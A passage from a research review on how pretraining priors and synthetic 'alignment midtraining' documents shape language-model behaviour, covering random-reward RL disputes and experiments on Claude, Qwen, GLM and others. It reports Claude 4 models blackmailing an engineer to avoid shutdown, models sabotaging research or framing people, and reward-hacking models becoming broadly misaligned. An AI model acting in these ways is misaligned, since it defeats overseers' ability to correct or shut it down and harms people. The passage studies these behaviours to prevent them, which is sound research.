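Training on answers alone nearly matched ordinary instruction tuning. To explain this, Hewitt and colleagues measured how often each pretrained model gave the real answer to an instruction a higher probability than an answer to a different instruction. Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time before any tuning and 77.4% after instruction tuning. The pretrained model could already match answers to instructions, but it gave all such answers too low a probability to produce them.

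Even models trained only on poems or only on programs gave sensible answers when asked how US states got their names. A model trained on math problems used the format of those problems mainly for similar questions, though it often ended unrelated answers with four hash marks and a number, as its training examples did. By contrast, nearly everything the model trained on chess wrote was a chess game, perhaps because almost all games open with one of a few moves.

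Hewitt and colleagues then dropped training and adjusted Llama 2's word probabilities by hand, multiplying them by a second set of probabilities as in guided decoding. They used three rules:

1. Make it gradually more likely that the answer ends.
2. Penalize tokens the answer has already used.
3. Change the probabilities of 15 tokens by a fixed amount throughout. For example, "I" and "We" become less likely, because the pretrained model used them to refuse ordinary requests.

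With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned version. Removing any one rule lowered its win rate to between 10% and 16%. None of the rules depends on the content of the request.

These experiments are good evidence that a model learns to connect requests with answers in pretraining, but much weaker evidence about how good the answers are, since a win rate of 24% means losing about three comparisons in four. The test also measured general helpfulness, so it doesn't show how these models would respond to harmful requests. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that, for safety, a developer who trains a model for one narrow task should test it as if it were a general chatbot, because it may follow many other kinds of instructions too.

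### Rewards that carry no information

In all of these experiments, people still gave some indication of what they wanted. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed this in *Spurious Rewards* by training models on mathematics problems with rewards assigned by coin flip, using GRPO, as SIGMA does. They also tried rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label, and rewarding any answer with something in the box for the final result. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from its starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

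| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority answers | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Coin flips | 21.4 |
| Anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the uninformative rewards. Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code when solving problems. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions and predicted the output, since it had no way to run the code. It got 61% of those problems right, compared with 28% when it reasoned in words alone. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, it used code in about 90% or more of its solutions.

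The researchers then changed this habit directly by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python," which raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by almost 22 points. A fine-tuned OLMo 2 model wrote code 98% of the time, but it was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without it. Rewarding this model for wrong answers or for formatting lowered its accuracy. When the same rewards also required an answer without Python, its accuracy rose by 5.5 and 8.9 points, respectively. Rewards with little information can therefore strengthen a common habit even when the habit lowers accuracy.

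It is harder to explain why coin-flip rewards would strengthen any behavior, since on average they favor no answer over any other. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.6 can rise by 0.12, while one with a probability of 0.05 can rise by only 0.01. They argue that this asymmetry gradually favors whatever the model already tends to write. When they turned clipping off, the steady gains disappeared, and results varied by chance from run to run.

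Two replies dispute this account. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer set of problems, the rate was 0% for both models. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable.

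Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's official chat template had lowered its starting score, so part of the apparent gain only made up for an unsuitable prompt. They conclude that random rewards mainly help Qwen retrieve memorized answers. But long arithmetic expressions are a narrow test, so a change in reasoning habits may also have contributed to the gains on the original problems. For example, Shao and colleagues had observed that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems.

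In the second reply, *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject clipping as the source of the improvement. They derive a bound on clipping's effect and argue that the effect is too small to teach a model anything, though clipping makes the model's output less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen model, so contamination of Qwen2.5-Math can't be the whole explanation. However, they cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent gains from random rewards and attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

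*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026) searches for the layers that switch a model from reasoning to recall. It selected questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterward, and treated them as leaked, which assumes much of what is in dispute. As of October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, but it finds agreement that a strong prior can outweigh the reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to probe what a model can already do.

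Partly wrong rewards also affect models differently. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* replaced correct answers with the model's most common wrong ones. Qwen tolerated up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science, but its performance on graph problems declined at 50%, as Llama's did. Tolerance therefore depends on the model's knowledge of the subject.

A random reward contains no information about the task, so any reliable gain must come from the starting model and the training algorithm. Random rewards are therefore a useful control for methods said to need no labels. Shafayat and colleagues tested majority-vote rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model that gained 21 points from random rewards. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues stress that such large gains need not mean the model has become more capable.

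### Is relying on the prior an advantage?

There is a good argument for using what the model already knows, because nobody can list every case that a word such as "harm" covers, and a pretrained model has read about many of them. Kundu and colleagues suggest that long lists of rules may become less effective as models grow more sophisticated. Their results give this some support, since one general idea produced a better judge of ordinary harm than human labels did. Lin and colleagues' prompt with one exemplar is another example, because a short description made a pretrained model refuse requests it would otherwise have answered.

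The objection is that people can read the description but not the understanding the model uses to interpret it. Kundu and colleagues call this "a potentially huge problem" with their own approach and warn of unpredictable failures. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model's interpretation may favor perspectives common in its training data, and that developers may have trouble noticing this before release. The differences between reward models make the concern realistic, although nobody in these experiments gave the same constitution to several pretrained judges.

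Human labels do not avoid the problem, because the reward models that Christian and colleagues studied inherited their leanings despite such labels. Developers can only choose how much to rely on the prior. Labels reduce its influence, and 100,000 of them nearly closed one gap, although the gap with Qwen remained. But labels correct only what they cover, and Christian and colleagues caution that more labels might be needed when many values are at stake.

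The differences between models may be small compared with what they have in common. Even the Llama-based reward models had more communion words than agency words among their top answers, so the split between "Love" and "Freedom" may exaggerate the disagreement. Comparing several models' interpretations of the same principle would better show how much they disagree. But agreement would not prove that the interpretation is right, since the models were trained on much of the same text and could have learned the same mistakes from it.

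The dispute over random rewards suggests that it would be difficult to check whether a model has misread a principle. After more than a year, researchers still disagree about whether one widely studied model was reasoning or remembering, even though the problems had known answers. Questions about harm have no such answers to check against. The results on self-identity suggest that a developer can correct a misreading by adding a specific principle, but only after noticing it.

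## Changing the starting model with documents about its intended character

The methods so far take the starting model's prior as given, but developers can also change it before assistant training begins. They have a language model write many ordinary-looking documents, such as blog posts, research papers and short stories, that describe how an AI should behave and why. They then continue pretraining on these documents, usually in midtraining. In the reward formula from the first section, this changes the old probabilities that every later reward multiplies.

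Researchers call this approach alignment midtraining or synthetic document fine-tuning. It needs no preference labels, and the documents do not have to show an assistant answering a user. But many of them describe an AI handling a particular case well, so they still demonstrate the desired behavior, in the third person. Afterward, developers still train the model on example conversations so that it can act as an assistant. People also write the specification that the documents explain.

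### Text about AI in the pretraining data

Pretraining text contains a great deal about AI, including science fiction in which it turns on people. To measure the effect of such text, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents about AIs behaving well or badly, which made up about 1% of the training text. They then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in situations with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the assistant can make its successor loyal to the developers' specification or to the assistant's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

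| Text about AI | Questions used to write the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second column is better evidence because, for each question in the first, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose well, so the model had trained on something close to the answers. A model choosing at random between the two options would score 50%, so even the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI showed no overall preference for misbehavior.

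The benefit lasted through fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training data included documents about aligned AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training produced most of the improvement. But after the same assistant training, the model given documents about misaligned AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

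OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar oddity. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, using the aligned ones in one run and the misaligned ones in another. They then trained both models, and a third that had been trained on neither set, to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On most chat tests, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the third model. On tests where the model acts as an agent, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

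OpenAI suggests that both sets may have helped by making alignment a more prominent subject for the model, regardless of how the AIs in the documents behaved. If so, the large difference Tice and colleagues found between good and bad examples may apply mainly to questions that resemble the documents.

### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Anthropic used documents to address a failure in Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in the Agentic Misalignment test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes: training for good behavior had accidentally rewarded blackmail, other training had generalized badly, or the behavior came from pretraining and survived because safety training did not cover such situations. They concluded that the third was largely responsible.

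Nearly all of Claude 4's training for helpful and harmless behavior had consisted of ordinary chat, without software tools like the ones in the test. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, so the effect of its safety training seems to have depended partly on the name.

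They then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Misbehavior fell significantly, although the stories were not about blackmail. Reinforcement learning also reduced misbehavior in a model that had not been trained on such documents. They take this as evidence that training had not caused the problem.

This evidence supports their explanation but does not rule out the others, because stories could counteract a habit whatever its origin. The reinforcement learning run used only tasks that target harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about whether training on coding or other skills had made matters worse.

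### Good actions with and without the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated transcripts (30 million tokens) in which an AI passed up a tempting chance to do something unethical. This reduced the model's average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

They then generated new answers with an extra prompt about, for example, honesty and respect for rules, and removed the prompt before training. The AI again did the right thing, but was more likely to discuss its values and the ethics of the situation. This discussion appeared in the answers themselves because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning. Training on the best of these sets of answers reduced misbehavior to about 3%.

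The most efficient dataset put the user in the difficult position instead of the AI. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defenses should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, because people who know the grid should decide. It suggests letting the defenses take small, reversible measures automatically and requiring human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service.

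| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists temptation and discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user on a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the larger set with about 1/28 as many tokens, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment. The broader result matters because training on near-copies of a test can improve the score without fixing the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

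Claude had written each piece of advice with a prompt encouraging it to follow the constitution, then reviewed and rewrote it with the relevant section in view. Without the rewriting, misbehavior was 19%, barely lower than with no training. In the SIGMA experiments, by contrast, most of the gain came from answering with the specification in view.

These datasets consist of demonstrations, although a model wrote them. People supplied the constitution, read generated prompts, and wrote advice on improving them, such as making users sound less organized. The comparison does not completely isolate ethical reasoning, because the model may have learned to declare its values as well as to reason from them. The best extra prompt described the AI as "deeply opposed to deception", and in a published training answer the AI says the same about itself.

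### Documents about Claude's constitution

The next experiments again used documents, this time about the constitution itself. Claude wrote them in several stages, starting with a list of document types and ending with a draft and a rewrite. Some criticized the constitution, because some real writing about it would too. A large set of these documents, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling when the set reached 350 million tokens.

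The stories can describe what a character is thinking, which is hard to do in a chat transcript. Many showed the AI setting boundaries or staying calm in ordinary but difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether this emphasis on psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

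They also converted documents into questions and answers with the same content. The documents worked better for teaching the constitution, perhaps because a model learns most of its facts from documents and mainly learns from chat how to use those facts. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) found a larger difference on attacks meant to draw out harmful answers. The attack success rate stayed at 22.8% when the researchers used a safety corpus for fine-tuning, but fell to 7.5% when they used the same corpus for midtraining.

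In Anthropic's experiments, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, but in OpenAI's it mostly faded. The two groups used different documents, and Anthropic's reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness while OpenAI's targeted reasoning. Either difference could explain the results.

### The same cheese and different values

Documents could also influence what a model learns from later demonstrations. Chloe Li and colleagues introduced Model Spec Midtraining for this purpose in 2026. In one experiment, they trained some models on documents that connect a preference for cream cheese with affordability, and others on documents that connect it with America. They then fine-tuned both groups on the same answers favoring cream cheese. This fine-tuning generalized toward different values depending on which documents the model had been trained on.

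If this works reliably, developers could demonstrate a few behaviors and use documents to determine the principle a model infers from them. But documents about America might make a model more favorable to America without any fine-tuning. To separate the two effects, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, calculated

interaction = T(documents and fine-tuning) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

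T is how strongly the model shows the value in question, such as favoring America. An interaction above zero means that the documents had a larger effect when cheese fine-tuning followed. Two invented cases show the difference:

| | Neither | Documents only | Fine-tuning only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents act directly | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Documents change what fine-tuning teaches | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

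Both models end at 0.55, so comparing only the final models would not distinguish the two cases. In the first case, the documents add 0.30 with or without fine-tuning. In the second, they add 0.05 without fine-tuning and 0.30 when fine-tuning follows.

Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models as closely as they could without some of the original data and code, which were not public. The table gives the interactions, with an asterisk where the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

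| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160* |
| Gemma | 0.115* | 0.043* |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092* |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199* | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084* | 0.062* |

The experiments gave strong evidence that documents change values directly, but only weak evidence that documents change what fine-tuning teaches. The interactions between documents and fine-tuning average about 0.06. Nemo had the largest interaction for affordability and almost none for America, while Llama showed the reverse. Still, seven of the twelve intervals lie above zero and none lies below, which would be very unlikely if there were no interaction. However, the intervals come from one training run per condition, so they don't show how much a second run might differ.

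A positive interaction can also occur when fine-tuning lowers the score. OLMo's interaction for America was 0.092, but after training on the documents about America, the model favored America less with cheese fine-tuning than without. The interaction is positive because the same fine-tuning lowered the score even more in the model that had not been trained on any such documents.

Baines and colleagues had better results when they used Agentic Misalignment to test the models that Li and colleagues had released. Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 67% of the time at first, 48% after fine-tuning on examples that followed a specification, and 3% when it was also trained on documents before the fine-tuning. For Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning alone reduced the rate from 51% to 14%, and adding documents reduced it only slightly further, to 11%.

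### When a few demonstrations point the other way

In real training data, some demonstrations will contradict the specification. Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented job in which an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. The AI can follow a charter, under which it must consider crews' qualifications and favor those with less recent work, or it can choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples where the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the two differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

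When 164 of the examples, or 2%, were then replaced with cases where the AI chose profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Opposing examples also reduced the profitable choices of a model trained on documents about maximizing profit, from 92% to 46%.

The drop from 90% to 13% is less surprising than it looks. The other 98% of the examples fit both motives, so the only evidence in the fine-tuning data about which motive was right favored profit. If each profit example counted as separate evidence, it would have to shift the odds by only about 2.5% to produce that drop. Real training data would usually include some clear examples of the intended motive too. But when Baines and colleagues used 10% of examples for each motive and left the rest ambiguous, the effect of the documents still weakened.

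In ordinary conversation, the two charter models described and endorsed the charter about equally, although one of them seldom followed it, so asking a model about its values would not have revealed the problem.

On Agentic Misalignment, training on the documents gave Qwen2.5 some protection against opposing examples. With 2% opposing examples, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 31% of the time, compared with 65% for the model that had not been. With 20%, the document-trained model misbehaved 67% of the time, the same rate as before any of this training.

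The documents also only partly taught rules that fine-tuning did not demonstrate. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Documents raised GLM's adherence to the other two from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions. Part of the gain therefore came from demonstrations inside the documents, which is a problem if developers hope to use documents to teach behavior they cannot demonstrate.

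Baines and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have better methods than the public ones used in the study. The job they invented is also much simpler than a constitution, and they did only one training run for most conditions.

### New associations and old ones

Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether documents could at least prevent the emergent misalignment that can follow, which Kolář's method also targets. Earlier researchers had prevented this misalignment with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case, so that it does not learn the cheating as part of a bad character.

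Jose and Stastny put the same idea into about 56,000 documents, which present cheating as a way for developers to find flaws in their tests. After training on them, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct described cheating favorably and defended this view in debate. They then trained it on coding problems that rewarded cheating. The documents made its misalignment worse, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for models trained without them. Inoculation prompts, by contrast, prevented the misalignment.

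In another experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote documents connecting cheating with particular ethical opinions, and models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions. They conclude that documents can create a new association but can't easily replace an existing one, in this case the association between cheating and being misaligned. This fits the cheese experiment, since a model has little reason to already connect cream cheese with affordability. But they started from a finished assistant, so their result may not apply to documents added before assistant training.

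In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token to avoid existing associations. In their documents, the token marks a "quarantine" mode where AIs may misbehave for research. After assistant training, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model to give dangerous advice in this mode, then tested it without the token. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same prompts but not trained on the documents. The results did not hold reliably for models of 30 and 550 billion parameters, and simple inoculation prompts worked better.

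### Knowing a specification without following it

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes the practical difficulties. The team wrote a list of traits for Gemini 3 Flash, trained the model on documents about an AI with those traits, and then trained it on example conversations. The documents helped on most tests of unfamiliar situations. But they spent weeks without a positive result, often because the training damaged the model's other abilities. Early versions could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

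Repetition in the generated text caused some of the trouble. In many documents, a character criticized Gemini and then suddenly realized that it had been right. The team also warns that if every document shows a trait where it is appropriate, the model may learn to show it everywhere. In their chat data, examples of asking for clarification taught the model to ask for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

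*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a speculative post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a more capable model might recognize that its developers fabricated the documents and conclude that they had tried to deceive it. In replies, other researchers pointed out that there is no evidence of this and that developers could tell the model what the documents are for. One reply cited a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, which found that a source's stated reliability made little difference to whether a model absorbed its claims. The post's author answered that the study used about 20 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues generated 11 billion.
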